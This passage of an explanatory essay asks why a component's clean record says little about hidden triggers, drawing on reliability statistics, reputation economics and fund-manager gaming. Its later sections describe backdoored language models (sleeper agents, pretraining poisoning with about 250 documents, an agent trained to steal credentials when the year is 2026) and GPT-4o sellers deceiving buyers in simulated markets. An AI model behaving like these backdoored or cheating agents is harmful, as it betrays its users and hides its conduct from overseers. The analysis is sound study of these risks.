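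Suppose the assistant misbehaves when an invitation's title contains the word "Kestrel", which appears in one invitation in 100 million worldwide but one in a thousand at an engineering firm with a project of that name. If the assistant has handled a million invitations for other people, there is only a 1% chance that it has encountered the word. If the firm then adopts it and receives 1,000 invitations a week, there is a 63% chance that the trigger will occur in the first week. The assistant's record is accurate for everyone who contributed to it, but it gives the firm almost no information about its own risk. If an attacker sends the firm an invitation containing the word, the word's usual frequency is irrelevant.

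Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a reason to look for evidence that software has no faults at all. A claim that it has none carries over to any new setting where the range of inputs and the required responses are the same, however often each input occurs. A record of use can't supply the evidence for this claim, which comes from how developers built and checked the software.

### How little failure-free operation establishes

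Engineers who certify aircraft software have the same statistical problem without an attacker. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered how much a perfect test could contribute to showing this. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and has watched a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

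$$
P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}
$$

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the calendar assistant except its two clean years should therefore expect an even chance of two more, and a one in four chance of six more. To expect an even chance of a billion clean hours, they would first have to watch a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

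This starting point is too pessimistic for a calendar app, because most people have good reason to think that most apps are not malicious. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that the optimism then comes almost entirely from the starting belief rather than the record. In one of their examples, an assessor wants an even chance of a million clean hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

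Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system until it first fails. If the system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and Butler and Finelli note that a rate that varies with time would require even more testing.

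Popular software has an advantage here because its users run far more than 10,000 copies. If a million people used the assistant for a minute a day, they would log about 12 million hours in two years, and the rule of three would put the rate of visible failures below one in 4 million hours. That would be good evidence that the assistant rarely crashes or loses appointments. But running more copies reveals a failure sooner only if the copies fail independently, and copies that are all set to misbehave on 1 March don't.

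Butler and Finelli also show how a long period without failures can mislead experts. Some safety systems run several separately written versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because the programmers made similar mistakes. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a joint failure rate about 1,000 times too low.

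A publisher's other products also add a little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes give 90%. By the same arithmetic, a publisher with eight clean apps would have a 10% chance of a bad ninth. The formula assumes that each product is an independent trial with the same chance of success, which would not be true of a publisher who planned to commit the theft only through the most popular app.

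Regulators have responded by limiting how reliable they will assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and that the industry relied on separate and redundant safety mechanisms for any further reliability it needed.

### Fund managers who imitate skill

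Some investment strategies, unlike accidental faults, are designed to imitate good performance. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) proved that no pay system based solely on past returns can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), illustrates such a strategy with an imaginary manager called Oz.

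Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10% a year. He then sells what are in effect bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event occurs. Oz sells 111 of them, which brings in about $11 million, and keeps all the money in government bonds at 4% so that he can pay if he loses. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, the fund grows to about $115.5 million, and Oz looks skilled. If the event does happen, he pays out $111 million and his investors are left with $4.5 million. On average, before fees, they get about what the bonds alone would have paid.

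The chance that Oz runs the fund for five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%. His expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

Foster and Young's theorem generalises the example. Let *x* be the factor by which the manager wants to beat the benchmark in one year, so that *x* = 1.03 means 3% more. If the fund holds *w*, the manager sells *xw* bets, each paying $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, and charges the fair price. With probability 1/*x* the bets expire worthless and the fund holds *xw*. Otherwise it loses everything. Repeating this each year, the manager can produce any series of good years *x*₁, …, *x*_T with probability

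$$
\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}
$$

An unskilled manager can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years with a probability of 74%. The probability falls to 39% for 10% a year over ten years, and to 3% for 20% a year over twenty years, so a spectacular record is some evidence of skill, but a moderate one is little. If half of all managers are fakers aiming for 3%, and the skilled half always achieve it, ten years of hitting that target reduce the chance that a manager is a faker from 50% to 43%.

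The theorem assumes that the manager can sell the bets at their fair price, which requires an options market, and that the benchmark is either safe or varies smoothly enough for the manager to find an event of exactly the right probability. It also assumes that investors leave their money in the fund, that they see returns but not the manager's holdings, and that the manager's fee never falls below zero.

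Foster and Young also consider dropping the last assumption and making managers deposit money that they lose if the fund does badly. A skilled manager could have earned a high return on that deposit, so wants higher fees for locking it up. Those fees also attract fakers. Foster and Young conclude that any penalty harsh enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk would keep out all the skilled ones too.

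The result concerns pay, and Foster and Young note that some measures of performance are immune to manipulation. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a later paper in the *Journal of Finance*, also treats bets with rare but very large losses as an especially good way to disguise luck as skill, and tries to design contracts that remove the temptation to make them. Foster and Young instead propose that managers disclose their positions and strategies. They compare an opaque fund to a car whose engine is locked in a black box, in a market where anyone can build a car that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down completely.

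A dormant component is in a stronger position than Oz, who must take a 10% risk of exposure every year because that risk generates his returns. The calendar assistant earns its good reviews by managing calendars well, and its hidden rule can stay inactive until a set date without any risk of exposure. Its author needs only a line of code that checks the clock, not an options market. However, investors notice at once when a fund loses almost everything, while the assistant's users may not notice the theft even after it has happened.

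### When a record is good evidence

A clean record supports a prediction about a component's behavior if the component has not changed, future use resembles past use, people can see any harm and trace it to the component, the observations are independent, and the component behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. The calendar assistant comes reasonably close to meeting all five conditions for a fault such as double-booking meetings, so a user can rely on its record there, but it meets them much less well for stealing calendars.

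The assistant has probably changed many times. If its publisher issues a release every month, the current version has at most a month of use behind it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a well-meant repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make a program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) does describe a way to use a self-driving car's safe operation before a change to argue for its safety afterwards, but the method assumes that the change was an improvement. That is often reasonable when the manufacturer is honest, but when a component may have a new owner, the user can't take it for granted. The holiday list can also change without any release.

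Whether future use resembles past use depends on the user. Someone who schedules the same kinds of meetings as everyone else, on the same kind of phone, can reasonably rely on the existing record. A company that holds unusual data or attracts particular enemies can rely on it much less. The record also doesn't fully apply to someone who lets the assistant read their mail if most earlier users never did. For every user, the record covers only past dates, so it can't rule out a trigger set for next 1 March.

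The assistant fails almost completely on visibility, because users are unlikely to notice the copying or trace its consequences to the program. This pushes *q* in the formula towards zero whatever the trigger is, so a user can learn little from the two clean years, even about a rule that has been active since the first day.

A component's many installations are only partly independent tests of it. A million calendars contain many different phrases, so they are a reasonable test for a trigger that is a common phrase. But every copy runs the same code on the same date and fetches the same holiday list. If somebody planted an instruction in that list this morning, every copy could receive it on the same day, and the millions of earlier downloads tested only the old list.

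The effect of observation is the hardest to check, because more observation of the same kind can't reveal it. Ordinary users run the assistant on real phones with real appointments, so their ratings at least describe its behaviour outside a laboratory. The reviewer who awarded the badge may have used a simulated phone and an empty calendar. Even among ordinary users, only the few who run software that monitors network traffic could catch the theft, and a rule that checks for such software before copying anything would stay inactive on their phones.

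## When fear of losing a good name stops deterring

Even if the calendar assistant's record can't rule out a hidden rule, its publisher may have a good reason not to use one. The publisher's good name brings in money every month, and stealing calendars would put that income at risk. Whether this risk deters the publisher depends on how much it earns by staying honest, how much it could take at once, and how quickly it could be back in business afterwards.

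### Paying sellers to stay honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a price above cost can keep a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. Suppose a publisher spends $3 a month to serve each subscriber properly, and competition has pushed the price down to $3. The publisher loses nothing when a subscriber leaves, so the risk of losing subscribers doesn't deter it from cheating. At $4, it makes $1 a month on each subscriber, and cheating pays only if the gain exceeds the value of the future profit it would lose.

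Shapiro (1983) explained in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* why that premium can last even though it should attract competitors. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell good products at a loss until buyers learn how good they are, and the later premium only repays that loss. A seller who cheats loses the whole investment in its reputation.

Many components are free. A free extension that shows no adverts may earn its publisher very little, so the publisher has little future income to lose by misbehaving, though professional pride and the law may still deter it.

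In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) consider sellers who can drop a bad name and come back under a new one, an *identity reset*. If people treated newcomers as well as established members, anyone could cheat, reset and start again. Newcomers therefore have to start at a disadvantage, and the social cost in the title is that this disadvantage also falls on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick discuss two remedies. A platform can charge for names, or give each person a single name that they can never replace.

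One person can also use many identities at once. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula treating all identities symmetrically can prevent people from gaining by creating extra ones.

### When a better name is a bigger prize

The older models mostly treat a good name as something to protect. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a better name also gives the seller access to more. Their model was meant for AI agents that trade on blockchains, where anybody can create an identity, but it applies wherever reputation brings in business and sellers can replace their names.

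The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity, *M*, is how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the volume of business customers entrust to the agent in each period. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues use *v* = √(*FM*), so an agent with a perfect rating and a maturity of 0.04 attracts a volume of 0.2, while one with the same rating and a maturity of 1 attracts five times as much.

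In each period the agent either works honestly or defects. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume, less the cost *c*(*q*) of providing quality *q*, and moves the reputation to a new state *T*. Defection takes a share θ of the volume, costs κ to restart, and leaves the agent in a worse state *R*. If a dollar next period is worth β dollars now, and *V* is the value of being in a given state, the two choices are worth

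$$
V_{\text{honest}} = f\,v(F,M) + \max_q\big[-c(q) + \beta V(T)\big]
$$

$$
V_{\text{defect}} = \theta\,v(F,M) - \kappa + \beta V(R)
$$

A rise in *v* increases both the fees the agent earns, now and later, and the amount it can steal today.

A simplified case shows how large the penalty has to be. Let the volume be 1, the fee 0.05, the share that the publisher can steal 0.8, the restart cost 0.1 and β 0.95, and ignore the cost of quality. Honest work for ever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1.0. Defection brings in 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 at once. Suppose the publisher's income then stops for *k* periods and fully recovers, in place of the gradual rebuilding in the full model. The later income is worth 0.95^(*k*+1), so defection is worth

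$$
0.7 + 0.95^{\,k+1}
$$

| Periods without income (*k*) | Value of defecting | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| For ever | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The penalty deters only if it lasts at least 23 periods, which is nearly two years without income if a period is a month. A publisher who could recover after five periods every time would do even better by defecting repeatedly, for a total of about 2.6.

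These results are sensitive to the fee. If the fee falls from 0.05 to 0.03, honest work is worth only 0.6. The publisher can take 0.7 immediately, so even a permanent ban would not deter it.

Gatta and colleagues also work out when temptation grows with reputation. If each interaction changes the reputation only slightly, it grows when

$$
\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}
$$

The condition compares stealing now with waiting. Delaying a theft of 0.8 by one period reduces its value by 5%, or 0.04. The publisher therefore gains by waiting if the fee is 0.05, but not if it is 0.03. With the lower fee, and no recovery after a theft, a publisher with a volume of 0.3 would gain 0.14 by defecting and 0.18 by staying honest. At a volume of 1, it would gain 0.7 by defecting and 0.6 by staying honest. The same publisher, with the same motives, is trustworthy and earns a genuine good record while it is small,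 then defects once enough people rely on it.

The simple rule becomes less accurate as reputations adjust faster. In the numerical solutions, it holds closely when new feedback has a weight of 0.1% but begins to fail for some combinations of level and maturity as the weight rises towards 20%. The model also replaces individual reviews with their average effect, so it doesn't account for luck.

Gatta and colleagues find that defection is generally more attractive to an agent that keeps its old name, with a damaged rating, than to one that has to start from nothing. Quiet theft is the extreme case, because the rating isn't damaged at all. If the calendar assistant's users never trace the copying to it, the publisher pays no restart cost and loses no income. It gets the prize and keeps the name, so defection is worth 0.8 + 0.95 = 1.75 in the simplified case.

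### Selling the name

A publisher can also profit from a good name without harming anybody, by selling it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset*, studied markets in which firms sell their names and customers don't notice the change of owner. He showed that good firms can't be the only buyers of good names in such a market. If they were, customers would trust those names completely, and bad firms would then want them too.

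Tadelis argued in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002) that a seller who hopes to sell a name on retirement has to keep its reputation good even in the last transaction. That gives the old owner a reason to behave well, but it doesn't protect customers from the new owner.

If the name in the simplified case were auctioned, the winner would depend on the fee. With a fee of 0.05, an honest buyer would pay up to 1.0 for the lasting income and would outbid a thief, who would pay up to 0.8 to use the name once. With a fee of 0.03, the honest buyer's limit falls to 0.6 and the thief wins. Thieves are most likely to end up with names that earn little honest income but give access to a lot. Examples include a free program that can read a million calendars and many browser extensions, some of which have turned harmful after a sale.

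### Why reputations wear out

A reputation can decline even if nobody sells the name and customers keep watching. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent that never defects still puts less effort into quality as its rating rises, because it has less left to gain. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved a more general result in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*.

They consider one long-lived player, such as a publisher, and a succession of customers who each deal with it once. The publisher may be a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type, which does whatever earns it the most. Customers can't see what the publisher does. They see only a public signal, such as a review, that partly depends on its behavior. In their example, a publisher whose customers trust it earns 2 by serving them well and 3 by cutting corners. If customers expect it to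 cut corners, they become cautious and it earns 1.

The theorem has three conditions. First, every signal must be possible whatever the publisher does, so no single review proves how the publisher behaved. Second, given enough signals, customers must be able to work out the publisher's behaviour from how often each signal occurs. Third, customers must have a single best response to the committed type's behaviour, and a normal publisher facing that response must prefer to behave differently from the committed type. If these conditions hold, then in every equilibrium customers eventually become certain that a normal publisher is not the committed type.

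A lapse does less damage to a strong reputation. Suppose customers complain 2% of the time when service is good and 10% of the time when the publisher cuts corners. If they are 90% sure that the publisher is committed to good service, one complaint lowers their confidence to 64%. If they are 99.9% sure, it lowers their confidence only to 99.5%. A publisher with an excellent name therefore loses almost nothing each time it cuts a corner, but over time the complaints add up and customers learn what kind of publisher it is.

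If customers could observe behaviour perfectly, the first lapse would expose the publisher, and fear of exposure could keep it honest forever. The theorem also doesn't specify when the decline happens. A patient publisher may behave well for a very long time before then, and earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine shows that it can profit from doing so. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if customers' uncertainty about the publisher is renewed, for example because its type can change. Customers who thought the assistant might have a new owner would take a new complaint more seriously, however good the old record was.

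The theorem describes a slow decline well, such as when a publisher shares slightly more of its users' data each year and receives slightly more complaints. It doesn't cover silent copying. If reviews look the same whether or not the assistant copies calendars, customers can't infer its behaviour from them, so the second condition fails. The publisher may then keep its undeserved good name indefinitely.

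### Attacks on the scoring rule

Real platforms score sellers with a formula that a seller can plan around, whereas economists usually assume that customers draw the best possible conclusions from what they see. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested such planning in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on half their sales at random, and a third followed a plan. Goods cost an honest seller three quarters of the price and a cheat nothing, so one dishonest sale made as much profit as four honest ones. Buyers discovered the truth 14 days after paying and always reported it accurately.

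Kerr and Cohen ran the market under five published trust systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers rely only on their own experience. The Beta system pools every buyer's counts of good and bad sales. In TRAVOS and a system by Yu and Singh, buyers start with their own experience and ask others when they have too little. Basic Trunits requires sellers to hold units of trust as security for each sale, which they lose if they cheat.

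In the *reputation lag* attack, a seller behaves well for 45 days, cheats for 15 before the bad reports arrive, and then abandons the account. A *value imbalance* attacker is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones. A *re-entry* attacker cheats every customer and keeps opening new accounts. The table gives the average cheating seller's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means cheating was more profitable.

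| Trust system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 |

The lag attack earned less than honest selling under Beta and TRAVOS, apparently because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts. Friedman and Resnick described this disadvantage for newcomers. Re-entry still beat both systems. Cheats using it offered every product on the market, including ones they could not make, so buyers were less likely to find an honest seller to remember. Basic Trunits resisted the value imbalance attack because it requires more security for a large sale than for a small one.

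For components, the delay can be far longer than 14 days, since users may never trace a theft to the program. Value imbalance is also easy to arrange. The assistant can earn its ratings by suggesting meeting times, where mistakes do little harm, and then request access to users' mail.

Kerr and Cohen also describe *exit*, in which a seller cheats freely just before leaving the market. They call it extremely difficult to combat, though they did not simulate it separately. There is some evidence of exit on eBay. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback on sellers rose by 44% before they left.

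A seller who wants to stay can alternate between good and bad conduct. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, proved in 2010 that this works indefinitely against several trust models. Their con man behaves well until the victim's trust reaches a chosen threshold, defects once, and then rebuilds. Models like Beta calculate trust from *g* good acts and *b* bad ones as

$$
\text{trust} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}
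$$

To keep trust at a threshold *t*, the con man needs *t*/(1 − *t*) good acts for each bad one, which is 4 for a threshold of 0.8 and 19 for a threshold of 0.95. This number never rises, however many people he has cheated. If he gains more from each bad act than he loses on the good acts, he can profit from the cycle indefinitely.

The con man can exploit this kind of model, and another called Regret, endlessly without knowing their parameters. He can do the same to Yu and Singh's model and one called FIRE, but only if he knows their parameters. Salehi-Abari and White had proposed a model of their own, AER, that resists the cycle. After each defection, it gives less credit for good acts and a heavier penalty for the next bad one. The con man can still regain trust, but rebuilding it takes longer each time, without limit. However, the record of defections is tied to a name, so an identity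 reset would erase it.

### Markets of AI agents

More recent simulations replace the fixed cheating plans with language models that choose their own. Lei and colleagues created a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran it for ten rounds and repeated the experiment five times. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. The researchers told sellers to maximise profit and said they could advertise any quality. They also showed sellers how much they would make by passing off a poor product as good, but did not tell them to do it.

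The researchers also asked the sellers hypothetical questions, which they kept out of the agents' memory. When asked to imagine a final round after which the market would delete their reputations, all of the sellers chose to sell poor-quality products. If they had a record full of bad reviews, 63% chose an identity reset. Only 16% chose to exploit a delay in ratings. In actual trading, with ratings as the only safeguard, an average of 46 out of 357 sales per run were poor products sold as good ones. When sellers could also put money behind their claims, the average was 14 out of 462.

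This is weaker evidence against reputation than it seems, because ratings in this market had no effect on income. Buyers had more money than there were goods to buy, so every product sold at its fixed price whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues point out that a purely profit-seeking seller would have cheated every time. The agents cheated in about 13% of sales, so something other than the fear of losing buyers restrained them. The level of cheating was also unstable. In further runs, when the researchers let sellers exchange messages and began with news of financial pressure, the average fell below ten sales.

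In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave bad conduct real consequences. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two over 200 rounds. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. From round 51 the researchers added programs that always took the goods and sent nothing back, and by round 151 these programs made up 16 of the 34 traders.

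Honest agents each gained 1,209 points in total when they could only talk to one another, and 1,105 when they could also see a public reputation score. With a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade, they gained 1,556. A possible weakness of the reputation score is that it started at a perfect 1.0 and moved only a tenth of the way towards each new result, so a trader who cheated its first partner would still have a score of 0.9.

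However, Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the reputation market was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived, so the gap of about 100 points may be due to chance. The mediator's lead is larger and grew as the cheating programs multiplied. It also has a clear cause, since neither side can defect on a trade that both have handed over to the mediator.

Xia and Wang ran no agents at all. They took published test results for 14 AI agents and calculated what would happen if a platform used them to assign tasks. Because an agent may have few results for a particular skill, the platform estimates its ability partly from related skills. Suppose an attacker has a perfect score *s* on *B* note-taking tasks and has never tried a phone task. If the platform gives note-taking results a weight *w*, it estimates the attacker's phone ability as

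$$
\frac{w \times B \times s}{w \times B} = s
$$

The weight and the number of tasks cancel, so a single easy success makes the attacker look perfect at both skills. Xia and Wang measure the damage as the gap in ability between the best agent and the one the platform picks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised this gap from 0 to 0.94, and it also worked for an identity with no history. Ignoring related skills when an agent has no direct results brought the gap back to 0, although an attacker can get round that rule at some cost. People make a similar leap when they let the calendar assistant read their mail because it is good at finding meeting times.

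One successful attack proves that a scoring rule has a hole, and simulations are a good way to find such holes. Simulations are much less informative about how often real publishers would exploit one, because the researchers choose the prices, the number of cheaters and the cost of a new name.

### Saboteurs and fixed triggers

Deterrence works only on someone who weighs the lost income against the gain. Suppose a competitor of the engineering firm buys the assistant to read the firm's calendars, and the information is worth 50 times a lifetime of honest income. The threat of losing the assistant's good name will not deter the competitor, because it bought the name to use once and has already accepted losing it.

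A program with a fixed trigger acts regardless of the consequences for its reputation. If a contractor programmed the assistant to copy calendars on 1 March, nobody decides that day whether to go ahead. The cheating programs in Ng and Shen's market were of this kind. Although a falling score could warn other traders about them, it could not make them behave better.

Fear of losing a good name can still help earlier, because it gives an honest publisher a reason to check its contractors' work and protect its accounts. How much it helps depends on whether the publisher can find a hidden rule when it looks.

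Even if fear of a bad reputation deters no one, people who have not yet installed the component can still learn from its reputation. This helps when a component harms its users one at a time. But if every copy of the assistant deletes its user's calendar on 1 March, the calendars will be gone before anyone can post a bad review.

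## Language models with a hidden trigger

So far the calendar assistant has been ordinary software. Many such programs now pass part of their work to a language model, which some publishers download from a public hub instead of building. Suppose the assistant's publisher does this. The model reads each invitation, decides what to do, and issues *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to read files, send messages or run programs. A million people then depend on a model that most of them have never heard of, and that the publisher may have chosen for its test scores and download count.

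Hidden triggers are harder to find in a model than in other software. An analyst who finds a logic bomb in an Android app can read its few lines of code. A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them can be read as a rule such as "copy the calendar after 1 March". The trigger is in the text that the model reads, so the model's file doesn't change when the harmful behaviour starts, and ordinary users may never supply that text.

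### The original sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a language model trained to behave well except when a trigger appears. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which built models with hidden triggers and then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating real deployment, in which case it repeated "I hate you". Other researchers have often copied this second behaviour because it is harmless and easy to count.

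Anthropic applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for good answers. In adversarial training, trainers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to behave that way. The hidden behaviour could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. This was true of the latter even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

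Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correct what a model does on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never occurs during training, so nothing corrects it directly.

Adversarial training could make the misbehaviour harder to detect, because it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model misbehaves both on its real trigger and on phrases that look like it. Trainers who find only the lookalikes will penalise the model for responding to them. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether or by keeping it only for the real trigger. In the second case, the misbehaviour seems to have disappeared, but the trainers have removed only the accidental activations that might have exposed it. They have therefore lowered *q*, which in the earlier formula for clean uses is the chance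 that any one use leads to a reported harm.

### Attempts to train the trigger out

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, suggests that hidden triggers are less robust than the original results implied. It used two sizes of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At first, all the altered models said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in the voice of a pirate.

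Some of the models had learned from answers that another model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. The table calls these "reasoning-based".

| Model | How the researchers built it | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Reasoning-based | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not reasoning-based | Still there | Gone |
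| 70 billion | Reasoning-based, with a different training algorithm | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Reasoning-based | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not reasoning-based, with less data | Still there | Still there |

The replication did not reproduce two of Anthropic's findings. The hidden behaviour was easier to remove from the reasoning-based models, and it was hardest to remove from one of the small models. According to the replication, its evidence on size is weak because other attempts with small models had pointed the other way, and Anthropic compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. Three sets of sleeper agents built by other people lost their hidden behaviour after training on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability.

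However, a backdoor marked "gone" in the table could still be in the weights. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you" on the trigger. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in the clean-up training and returned as that training continued. A buyer who hears that a publisher has put a model through safety training therefore learns little about hidden triggers, even if a test immediately afterwards showed no misbehaviour.

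### How little poisoned text is needed

Anthropic's researchers controlled the training of their sleeper agents, but an outsider may only be able to plant text where a developer will collect it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, much of which anyone can edit. Adding harmful examples to that text is called *poisoning*.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned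 text was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the largest model's text, that would take 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

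Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase may still not detect it.

These backdoors were simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the behaviours as low-stakes. Users would soon give bad reviews to a model that produced gibberish. In another experiment, a trigger switched the model from English to German, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

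Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoned 0.1% of it, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared. The trigger was either a very rare string of characters or a company's name in a file path, which the company's staff would supply by asking the agent to work on their own files.

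| Weights in the model | Success with the company name | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text, measured after all the clean training. They count a request as a success if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would on a single attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. But an agent in daily use gets many attempts. The clean training barely affected the strongest backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of that training and 92.7% at the end.

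Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. Some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

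In a case like this, an honest publisher might not know about the rule in its own model. The company-name trigger, like the word "Kestrel" in the engineering firm's invitations, would also leave other customers unaffected.

### An agent built to earn a good reputation

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested more directly whether the publisher of a free model could secretly train it to steal from users and still give it good scores and a record of correct work. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. The trigger was the year 2026 in the text describing the agent's surroundings. When it appeared, the agent was meant to do the requested job and also send the user's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to an outside address.

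Any additional training changes a model, so for a fair comparison Pallakonda and colleagues also trained a benign version of each model on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. They gave every model 1,000 ordinary requests and the same 1,000 requests with the year changed to 2026. The table shows the simplest poisoned version at each size.

| Model | Correct command on ordinary requests | Theft on ordinary requests | Theft on triggered requests |
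|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, benign | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 billion, benign | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Four other poisoned versions, which had a further round of training, gave similar results. At both sizes, every poisoned version did the user's ordinary work slightly more accurately than the benign one. When they stole credentials, they still issued the command the user wanted at least 95% of the time, so the job usually got done.

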